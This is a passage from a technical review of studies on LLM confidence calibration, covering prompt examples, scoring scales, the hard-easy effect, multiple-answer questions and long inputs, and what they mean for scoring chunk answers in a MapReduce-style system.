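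Other text in the prompt can also raise stated confidence. When Zhang and colleagues put a sentence of praise before the question, such as "Your last answer was perfect", average confidence rose from 8.43 to 8.81 out of 10, and its correlation with token probabilities fell from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism also raised confidence and weakened the correlation. Telling the model to match its stated confidence to its token probabilities had no significant effect on either figure.

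The scores in the Jerry examples range from 0 to 5, and each clearly relates to the text, which should reduce the risk of bunching. In Zhou and colleagues' question about Cartwright, two of the model's three scores, 4 and 1.5, don't appear in the Jerry examples, so the model was not simply copying. But that is only one question. Counting the scores across a whole test set would show whether the model gives 3, 3.5 and 5 suspiciously often.

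### A test with three examples

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested whether three examples in the prompt made the stated confidence of three open models more accurate. They used TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They took the examples for each set from its training questions, so the examples closely matched the test questions.

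Their measure differs from the usual one. The prompt showed the model a question, without an answer, and asked how likely it was to answer correctly. The researchers then sampled 100 answers to each question and counted the number that were right, $c_i$. They compared the stated confidence $s_i$ with that share:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(s_i - \frac{c_i}{100}\right)^2$$

If the model gets a question right 60 times in 100, the ideal confidence is 0.6, whichever answer it gives next. Like Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe, such a score would estimate how well the model can answer from a chunk, not whether a particular answer is right.

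The usual Brier score, which compares confidence with one sampled answer, is higher on average by an amount that depends on how much the answers vary from sample to sample. Yang and colleagues prove that this amount does not depend on the stated confidence. Adding examples would therefore change both versions equally, on average, as long as the model still states its confidence for the question and not for a particular answer.

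| Questions | Model | No examples | Three examples | Same score every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Olmo-3-7B | 0.0444 | 0.0423 | 0.041 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 0.0455 | 0.0429 | 0.041 |
| GSM8K | gpt-oss-20b | 0.0247 | 0.0237 | 0.027 |
| TriviaQA | Olmo-3-7B | 0.2717 | 0.2802 | 0.191 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.2459 | 0.2724 | 0.192 |
| TriviaQA | gpt-oss-20b | 0.1204 | 0.1217 | 0.158 |

The examples lowered the Brier score by 4% to 6% on GSM8K and raised it by 1% to 11% on TriviaQA. The last column gives the Brier score for always stating the model's average accuracy as its confidence, calculated from the accuracies and the random baseline in the paper. On GSM8K, Olmo and Qwen did slightly worse than this both with and without examples. On TriviaQA they did much worse, and the examples widened the gap.

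Shifting every score by the same amount can't explain the gains on GSM8K. Such a shift can lower a Brier score by at most the square of the average overconfidence or underconfidence. Without examples, every model's ECE on GSM8K was at most 0.018, so a shift could have gained at most about 0.0003. The actual gains were between 0.0010 and 0.0026, so the examples must have changed some scores more than others. They may have improved the ranking, but they may also have drawn the scores closer together. That would improve the Brier score of a model that does worse than it would by giving every answer the same score, but it would make the scores less useful to a reducer.

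The published results don't show which of these happened. Yang and colleagues measured ranking only for the prompt without examples, and they don't report the scores that the examples contained. If those scores were high, they would do more harm on TriviaQA than on GSM8K, because the models answered only 49% to 65% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 93% to 96% of GSM8K questions.

### Can a model learn from its own scored mistakes?

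The Jerry examples show the model how someone else would score a claim. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the model's own past scores in the prompt, along with the results.

The model first plays a game of 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. It picks one of $k = 4$ options, states a confidence $c$ between 25% and 99%, and receives points:

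$$\text{right: } 30\log_2(kc), \qquad \text{wrong: } 30\log_2\frac{k(1-c)}{k-1}$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns only 60, but a wrong one loses 187. The scoring rule rewards a model for stating its actual chance of being right. A model that is right 70% of the time averages about 19 points per question if it states 70%, and about 13 if it states 90%.

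The program then writes out the game as a list. Each entry gives the model's answer, its confidence, the correct answer, the points and the running averages, followed by a comment such as "You are currently overconfident." The entries in the published excerpt don't include the questions, so the model can learn from them that it is usually too confident, but it can hardly learn which kinds of answer deserve high confidence. Fang and colleagues say the method needs no labelled calibration set, though the game needs the correct answers to its 50 questions.

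The researchers tested four models on three other question sets, TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options). The full method reduced the average ECE from 0.311 to 0.130. However, it also included an instruction to think step by step, so they measured the effects of the two changes separately.

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
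| Game record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Reasoning alone produced 80% of the improvement in ECE, largely because the models got more answers right. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, for example, rose from 13% to 85% once it could write out its working, so its high confidence was more often justified.

The game record helped less, but its benefit carried over to tasks that were not in the prompt. Adding it to the reasoning prompt lowered the ECE for all 12 combinations of model and question set. The average fell from 0.271 to 0.236 on MMLU-Pro, from 0.172 to 0.118 on TriviaQA and from 0.057 to 0.036 on GSM8K.

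The ranking did not improve in the same way. With reasoning already in the prompt, adding the game record lowered the AUROC in eight of the 12 combinations. Without reasoning, the record helped the two models whose confidence had been least informative, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, and hurt o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b. One would expect this if the record mainly makes a model less confident in all its answers.

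Such advice can be wrong for a new task. Without the record or the reasoning instruction, gpt-oss-20b was well calibrated on GSM8K, with an ECE of 0.011. The record raised the ECE to 0.049, probably because the model lowered justified confidence. A chunked system could have the same problem if its examples came from harder texts than the ones it reads.

Fang and colleagues also replaced the points rule with a linear one, in which a right answer earns $c - 1/k$ and a wrong answer loses the same amount. Under this rule, a model that is right 70% of the time would earn the most by always stating 99%, so the rule doesn't reward honesty, although they say both rules do. Even so, the average ECE was only 0.011 worse than with the original rule, well within the variation between runs. The exact scoring rule may therefore matter less than the comments about overconfidence. No version of the experiment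 replaced the record with the single sentence "you tend to be overconfident", so it is unclear how much the 50 rounds of detail added.

That matters for cost because the record takes up 1,500 to 3,000 tokens and a chunked system would have to include it in every map call. In an 8,000-token window, such as Llama3-70B's, the record could take up more than a third of the space otherwise available for the text.

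### How many examples are enough?

More rounds of the game did not reliably help. Fang and colleagues tried 10, 25, 50 and 100 rounds with two of the models. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's ECE worsened from 0.077 after 10 rounds to 0.106 after 50, while Gemma-3-27B's improved from 0.055 to 0.014. On MMLU-Pro, Llama's ECE worsened from 0.329 after 50 rounds to 0.382 after 100. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

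Ordinary examples, which show a question and its answer without a confidence score, can make a model more certain. In *Uncertainty Unveiled*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave small open models up to several hundred such examples and measured uncertainty by how widely the models spread their probability over the possible answers. On easy classification tasks, the first few examples reduced uncertainty quickly. On logic puzzles, uncertainty did not fall much until the models had several hundred examples. Repeating the same four or ten examples many times did not have the same benefit as adding new ones, so the length of the prompt did not cause the reduction.

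Accuracy rose along with certainty in those experiments, which is a good sign, but Wang and colleagues did not ask the models to state their confidence. Their results support giving a model more examples of the task itself, but they don't show that six claims about Jerry are too few to teach a scoring scale.

### Does it matter whether the scale ends at 5, 10 or 100?

LLM×MapReduce scores answers out of 5, ToM scores them out of 10, and many other systems use percentages. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) compared scales on six models and three sets of questions. They asked for whole numbers and gave no scored examples.

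On the 0-to-100 scale, each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of its scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right. If it scored two chunks independently at that rate, they would tie at 100 almost half the time. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found even stronger bunching when models rated partial solutions from 0 to 99, with the models typically choosing 98 or 99.

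To measure discrimination, Dai and Wang counted the share of right answers with high confidence, $H$, and the share of wrong answers with high confidence, $F$. They converted both to positions on a standard normal curve and took the difference, which they call meta-d′:

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

It is 0 if right and wrong answers are equally likely to get high confidence, and rises as high confidence becomes more common for right answers than for wrong ones. The table shows averages over the six models.

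| Scale | Meta-d′ | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1.36 | 0.142 |
| 0 to 10 | 1.47 | 0.123 |
| 0 to 20 | 1.61 | 0.100 |
| 0 to 50 | 1.51 | 0.123 |
| 0 to 100 | 1.53 | 0.128 |

The 0-to-20 scale did best for every model and the 0-to-5 scale did worst on meta-d′. One likely reason is that models tend to choose multiples of five, and the 0-to-20 scale has few of them. In two open models, those multiples received more than 90% of the probability on the 0-to-100 scale and less than 70% on the 0-to-20 scale. Unusual ranges did not solve the problem. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, one model gave scores well outside it 21% of the time.

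Part of the advantage may come from how Dai and Wang define high confidence. Their cutoff is 90% of the scale, so only a 5 counts as high on the 0-to-5 scale, while both 19 and 20 count on the 0-to-20 scale. Some accuracies are also surprisingly low. GPT-5.2 got 78% on GSM8K, while the much smaller gpt-oss-20b got 96% in the tests by Yang and colleagues. If the program marked correct answers as wrong, the confidence results would be unreliable.

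These results don't show that LLM×MapReduce should change its scale. Its examples include a score of 3.5, so the model can use half marks, which gives it 11 possible values instead of six. The examples also partly show what the values mean, whereas Dai and Wang tested only scales with labels at the two ends. But it would be easy to try the Jerry examples with scores out of 20.

Numerical scores do seem better than yes-or-no judgements. They consistently worked better in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), where models checked answers against reference texts. That task is closer to scoring a chunk answer than recalling facts from memory is. Asking the model to reason first or highlight its evidence did not reliably help, so the benefit of reasoning that Podolak and Verma found may not extend to answers that a model can check against a text.

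### Which of the three effects has support?

The best evidence is that examples shift the overall level of confidence, since the record of past mistakes lowered the ECE on three tasks outside the record. The evidence that they improve ranking is weak, and in REHEARSE the ranking got worse more often than it improved. None of these experiments tested whether examples give scores the same meaning in every chunk, which is the effect that matters most for LLM×MapReduce. A direct test would collect answers marked 3 from different kinds of chunk, such as narrative and dialogue, and check whether they are right equally often in each kind, first without the examples and then with them.

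Any such result might hold only for the prompt and task tested. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) recommends checking confidence scores under the prompt that will be used in practice. Zhou and colleagues used separate prompts for retrieval, summaries, code and maths, which suggests that one set of scored examples may not suit every task.

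## Does calibration carry over from one task to another?

The same model can be overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another. In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues gave 11 models six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The averages for each set, calculated from the published figures for each model, show that the gap between confidence and accuracy varied considerably.

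| Question set | Task | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Scoring a supplied answer | 68.9% | 52.1% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7 |
| SciQ | Science trivia | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5 |
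| SAT-EN | Questions about a passage | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12 |

For HaluEval, accuracy means the share of supplied answers that were correct. On the other sets, the models scored their own answers. They were most overconfident on the logic puzzles and underconfident on the two easiest sets. Psychologists have documented this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in people since the 1970s.

SAT-EN is the closest of the six to a map call because the model answers from a passage in the prompt. Its results suggest that a model reading a clear chunk may state too little confidence.

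DeepSeek-V3 was overconfident on the logic puzzles, where its stated confidence was 63.8% and its accuracy was 34.9%, and underconfident on the reading questions, where its stated confidence was 72.9% and its accuracy was 94.8%. Its accuracy was about 60 percentage points higher on the reading questions, but its confidence was only about 9 points higher.

A test that mixed the two tasks could hide both errors. If DeepSeek-V3's average confidence and accuracy on each task stayed the same, then on 43 of the logic puzzles and 57 of the reading questions it would state an average confidence of 69% and get 69 of the 100 right. These errors would also not show up in the ECE wherever puzzles and reading questions received the same confidence scores, as in the earlier example of narrative and dialogue chapters.

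### A test in which only the difficulty changes

The six sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so comparing them can't show that difficulty causes the pattern. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to isolate the effect of difficulty. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a man who has reached 25, it might guess 78 and state a 35% chance that the guess is within five years of the truth.

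The questions don't describe real individuals. The researchers calculate the chance that each guess is right from the US government's life tables. For a guess $k$ and a margin of $r$ years, it is

$$p(k, r) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that a person of that sex and starting age lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age. They define difficulty as one minus the highest chance that any guess could achieve, so a narrower margin makes the same question harder.

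The models were overconfident with a one-year margin, stating 34.2% confidence on average when they had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a 20-year margin on the otherwise identical task, they were underconfident, stating 80.5% confidence on average when they had a 92.0% chance of being right.

The five models sold as reasoning models did much better than the six that the researchers classed as chat models.

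| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated with actual chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |

The best possible guesses would have averaged 56.8%, and both groups came close to that. The reasoning models' advantage therefore came from their confidence scores, not from better answers.

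The last row gives the slope of a line fitted to overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means stated confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means it doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so it was about as confident of being within one year as within 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash counted as a chat model, but its slope of 0.192 was close to those of the reasoning models.

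Some models may have known the life tables from training. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to look for signs of this in the written reasoning, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they excluded every response with even weak evidence, the ECE was 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models. This left three of the five reasoning models with only 35 to 45 responses each. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had 692, so its ECE of 0.037 is better evidence that a model can be well calibrated on LifeEval without the tables.

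### What happens when a document has easy and hard chunks?

The hard-easy effect doesn't require a general tendency towards boldness. It appears whenever stated confidence changes less than accuracy does. Between the one-year and 20-year margins, the actual chance of being right rose by 82 points and stated confidence by 46. A straight line through those two averages gives

$$c = 0.29 + 0.56\,a$$

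where $a$ is the actual chance and $c$ is the stated confidence. The two are equal at about 66%. Below that point the model is overconfident, and above it the model is underconfident. Whether a model looks overconfident on a whole test therefore depends partly on how many hard questions the test contains.

Suppose the same line held for chunks. An answer from a clear chunk that is right 90% of the time would score 0.79, and an answer from a difficult chunk that is right 40% of the time would score 0.51. The highest-score rule would still pick the better answer because the order is correct. But a program that discarded answers below 0.5 would keep both. If two difficult chunks gave the same answer and the program added their scores, the total would be 1.03, higher than the clear chunk's 0.79. With accurate scores, the total would have been 0.80 for the difficult chunks and 0.90 for the clear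 one, so the program would have chosen the clear chunk's answer.

Random error is also more likely to reverse the order of the scores when they are closer together. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. The difficult chunk would outscore the clear one about 1% of the time if confidence responded fully to difficulty, and about 9% of the time with the weaker response.

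Calibration may be worse on real documents than on LifeEval, whose questions show how hard they are by stating the margin. A chunk often has no such sign of difficulty, as with Pip's mistake about his benefactor, and a model can't lower its score for a difficulty it doesn't detect.

### Does doing well on LifeEval predict good calibration elsewhere?

Claude Sonnet 3.7's good calibration on LifeEval didn't carry over to the logic puzzles. Its ECE was 0.040 on LifeEval and 0.39 on the puzzles, where it stated 81% confidence and got 42% right.

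The reasoning models' calibration advantage also varied across question sets. On the logic puzzles, their average ECE was 0.19, against 0.40 for the chat models. On the reading questions it was 0.14 against 0.15, and on SciQ both groups averaged about 0.06. The advantage on the logic puzzles partly reflects accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECE of 0.05 or less on the puzzles because they solved more than 95% of them, which justified their very high confidence.

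Two reasoning models differed even more on HaluEval. The prompt presented each supplied answer as the model's own and asked for the probability that it was correct. OpenAI's o3 gave an average of 54%, with an ECE of 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%, though barely half the answers were right. A developer who uses a second call to score chunk answers would need to test that step separately, because a model that scores its answers well as it writes them may score them badly in a second call.

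### Are newer models better calibrated?

The hard-easy effect also appears in more recent tests. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared 12 models on standard and hard tasks. For every model, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was larger on the hard tasks, by 12 to 40 points. The Claude model went from 2.5 points underconfident to 19.6 points overconfident, and the GPT model went from 10.8 points overconfident to 37.2. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models with 16% to 29% accuracy on MMLU-Pro stated confidence 60 to 78 points too high.

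ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options. There were 50 questions in each of four categories:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- calculations in which one rounding error leads to a wrong option
- the exact word at a given place in a well-known book
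- facts that the model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

Each model answered every question three times. One person also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The last column below is $a(1-a)$, the Brier score a test-taker would get by always stating their own average accuracy $a$ as their confidence.

| Participant | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for a constant confidence |
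|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. But Claude Opus 4.6 leads on the Brier score only before rounding, and the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. The last column supports their conclusion better. Gemini's Brier score benefits from its higher accuracy, and its confidence scores improve on a constant by only 0.040. Claude's improve on one by 0.079, so they add more information about which answers are right.

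The results for related models were mixed. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both older Gemini 2.5 models in the test. Nearly all its confidence scores were either close to 25%, the value for a random guess, or between 80% and 100%.

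A quarter of the questions were unknowable, so a model could improve its overall result just by recognising them and stating 25% confidence. Recognising that a chunk doesn't contain the answer is a similar skill, but probably harder, because a chunk can contain a plausible wrong answer, whereas a model obviously lacks the information to answer a question about a kiosk in Madrid.

### The same models on charts, documents and expert questions

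Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested some of the newer models. On a quiz about charts and tables provided as images, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both got 97.1% right, but average stated confidence was 89.3% for Fable 5 and 97.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On harder questions about financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell to 82.9%, while its stated confidence was 98.5%.

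The document test had only 41 questions, each run three times, and Sánchez found that some of the study's conclusions depended on how strictly the program graded answers. The two tests also differed in more than difficulty, since one used images and the other text. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence did not fall when its accuracy did.

Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% confidence on the charts and got 84.3% right. Its accuracy was about the same as on ConfidenceBench, but its calibration was worse, so the test's overall difficulty can't fully explain the difference. Of its 16 errors, 11 were on the 34 one-step questions and only 5 were on the 68 two-step questions. It may have misread some charts without lowering its stated confidence.

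Overconfidence has been far greater on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 questions written by specialists in dozens of subjects. Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, reports a root-mean-square calibration error instead of the ECE:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\left(\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right)^2}$$

Squaring gives more weight to large gaps, so with the same bins this figure is never lower than the ECE. When the exam first appeared, models typically had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's results from February 2026, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 45.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 50 points. Claude Opus 4.6 had 34.4% and 46 points, and GPT-5 Pro had 31.6% and 49 points.

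These errors partly reflect how Scale AI chose the questions. Contributors had to submit questions that several leading models got wrong or, if the questions were multiple-choice, answered no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. On a test made from the other 200, it would state 80% confidence and get every answer wrong. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they may make some of the same mistakes as the models that were.

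Errors in the exam's answer key could also make the models look more overconfident than they are. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions might be wrong. The exam therefore shows how overconfident models can be on questions chosen to be hard for them, but it is a poor guide to their confidence on ordinary chunks of text.

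Rising accuracy also lowers the maximum possible overconfidence. A model that gets 10% right can be overconfident by as much as 90 points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 45.9% right, so its average overconfidence can't exceed 54.1 points. A falling calibration error on this exam may therefore show only that models answer more questions correctly.

Low accuracy doesn't always come with poor calibration. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 got only 41% right but had a calibration error of 0.13, close to its 0.141 on ConfidenceBench, where its accuracy was 74.5%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had errors of 0.12. On answers given the highest confidence rating, however, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini. A rule that accepts only the most confident answers would therefore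 work much better with GPT-5.2, even though the two models have the same overall error.

Developers' reports often give no calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine had results from dozens of tests, but none included calibration. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report did include it.

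### What if a question has several right answers?

Features of a task other than difficulty also affect confidence. For *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) built 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six right answers. Many of the questions share a template, such as asking for one person who won a given award between two years. Widening the range of years adds right answers without changing the rest of the question.

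The results for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, were:

| Measure | One right answer | Six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Confidence from agreement among samples | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| Confidence stated in a second call | 63.6% | 54.4% |
| P(True) from token probabilities | 79.2% | 75.4% |

The questions became easier, but every measure of confidence fell. Agreement fell the most, because the model could give a different right answer each time. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model has to name a painkiller that treats a headache and is available without a prescription. If 6 of 20 samples name acetaminophen, 12 name ibuprofen and 2 are wrong, 90% of the samples are right, but acetaminophen gets an agreement score of only 0.3.

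This problem was worse for larger models, perhaps because they can produce more of the right answers. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, the agreement score fell by 15.4 points for Llama-3.1-70B and by 5.6 points for the 8B version.

Stated confidence was far too high throughout and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.584 on questions with one right answer to 0.558 on an equal mix of all four kinds, but a small drop from such a low start isn't evidence of quality. Agreement's AUROC fell more, from 0.802 to 0.753, yet it was still much more useful.

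To fix this, Wang and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the sampled answers, which raised the AUROC on the mixed set to 0.767. The total estimates whether the model can give at least one right answer to the question. Every answer to that question gets the same score, so a reducer couldn't use it to choose between them.

In a chunked system, several right answers can look like a conflict. If the question is to name a convict in *Great Expectations*, one chunk may give "Magwitch" and another "Compeyson", and both are right. A rule that bases final confidence on agreement between chunks would make that confidence too low, while a reducer that reads the notes could return either name or both.

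### What if the answers are long?

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 open models. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple word problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They obtained a stated confidence and P(True) from the model after each response, and measured how often ten responses to the same prompt agreed.

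In models trained to follow instructions, stated confidence had no visible relation to accuracy and took only a few values, most of them high. P(True) was often close to 1 whether the response was right or wrong. The gpt-oss models, which are trained to reason, did somewhat better on the hardest questions. Only agreement followed accuracy closely across models and subjects.

This seems to contradict Ding's finding that GPT-4.1 models often agreed on wrong answers to GPQA questions. The question format may explain some of the difference. Müller and colleagues turned each four-option question into four judgements, one for each option, and measured agreement on each. A model that rejected every option in all ten responses would give completely consistent answers and be right 75% of the time. However, agreement also worked on arithmetic questions, where the model produced a number, so the format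 can't explain the whole result.

The evidence on stated confidence is also inconsistent. In Meyer and colleagues' small comparison, stated confidence did better than agreement for DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, but the questions were short and the models were newer than those Müller and colleagues tested. Müller and colleagues' models had up to 70 billion parameters and wrote long technical answers. A developer can't assume that a score that works for a name or date will also work for a chunk answer that contains several steps of calculation.

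### Ranking can carry over when the level does not

A model might rank its answers well on every task but use a different part of the scale for each. Suppose it gives these scores to answers from two kinds of chunk:

| Kind of chunk | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Dialogue | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The AUROC is 1 within each kind of text, so the ranking carries over perfectly from narrative to dialogue, but the level of the scores doesn't. If a narrative chunk gives a wrong answer and a dialogue chunk gives the right one, the highest-score rule picks the wrong answer, because it scores 0.7 and the right one scores 0.6. If there are as many right narrative answers as wrong ones, and the same number of each from dialogue, the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

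Ranking answers well within each task is therefore enough only if all the competing chunks are of the same kind. When a document mixes narrative with dialogue, or tables with prose, the confidence scores must also be comparable across those kinds of text.

Early experiments suggested that confidence levels carry over less reliably than rankings. Lin, Hilton and Evans, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic questions. It remained moderately calibrated on types of arithmetic that weren't in its training. In the same year, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before attempting a question, whether they would know the answer. The predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were less well calibrated there.

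A model's internal signals may also be specific to a task. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to estimate confidence from activations. The probes carried over between sets of questions that needed similar reasoning, but did so inconsistently between factual recall, logic and mathematics. This further limits methods like Miao and Ungar's, which use a probe to correct stated confidence.

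Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction fitted to a model's stated confidence on one task works on another. Thirteen models, most of them small, stated the probability that another model's answer was correct. The answers came from eight areas, including mathematics, reading, summaries and code. For 1,176 combinations of model and tasks, the researchers fitted the correction on one task and applied it to another.

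A correction to a model's confidence scores can fail on a second task even when accuracy is the same on both tasks, so comparing accuracy won't always reveal the failure. Suppose a model scores half its answers at 0.25 and half at 0.75, and these are right 25% and 75% of the time. On a second task it gives the same scores, but the answers marked 0.25 are right 75% of the time and those marked 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Accuracy and average confidence are 50% on both tasks, yet the scores are perfectly calibrated on the first and off by 50 percentage points on the second.

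In the experiments, the difference in accuracy only weakly predicted the error after transfer. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when a second model supplied the answers. A correction fitted on another task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a simpler correction fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task. Each test used only 24 answers, so individual results are uncertain. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer with a new kind of document should label a few answers from it before reusing a correction fitted elsewhere.

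## Do the scores hold up when the input gets longer or noisier?

The meaning of a chunk score can change with the input, even if the task stays the same. Chunks can get longer, a longer document can produce more of them, or each one can contain more text that is irrelevant or contradicts the right answer. These changes often happen together. For example, doubling the chunk length halves the number of chunks and puts more irrelevant text around each piece of evidence. But each change affects the scores differently, so the most useful experiments vary one at a time.

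### Is a model less accurate on a longer chunk?

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do worse on long inputs even when they can find everything they need. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the two. In a separate call, they had the model recite both word for word. With the longest inputs, Llama-3.1-8B recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU questions, but its accuracy on the questions dropped by 24.2%.

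The researchers then reduced the distraction. When they replaced the essays with blank spaces, accuracy still fell, even if the evidence came directly before the question. Finally, they masked the filler, so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the two. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was:

| Task | No filler | 3,750 masked tokens | 7,500 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens |
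|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 86.0% | 62.0% | 47.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1% | 84.4% | 82.8% | 66.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8% | 51.5% | 46.9% | 41.7% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3% | 51.8% | 35.3% | 7.3% |

Much of the drop in accuracy occurred within 7,500 tokens, about the size of the chunks that Llama3-70B can read. Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank spaces in the input, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0's rose by 6.2 points on GSM8K.

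The effect of length also varies between models in fact-checking. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that accuracy was typically lower with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens of context than with 2,000, even when the context contained the right evidence. But two Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. A developer therefore can't use the same formula to correct for length in every model.

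Lower accuracy would not harm calibration if confidence fell by the same amount. Du and colleagues did not record confidence, so their results don't show whether it did. If Llama's average confidence on MMLU had stayed the same, 30,000 masked tokens would have made the model 21 points more overconfident. The hard-easy effect suggests that confidence would fall, but by less than accuracy.

*GreekMMLU* (2026) found almost no correlation between the length of an exam question and a model's confidence in its answer. This is only mildly reassuring, because exam questions differ in length by a few sentences, while chunks can differ by thousands of tokens.

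### Does a longer input change the confidence itself?

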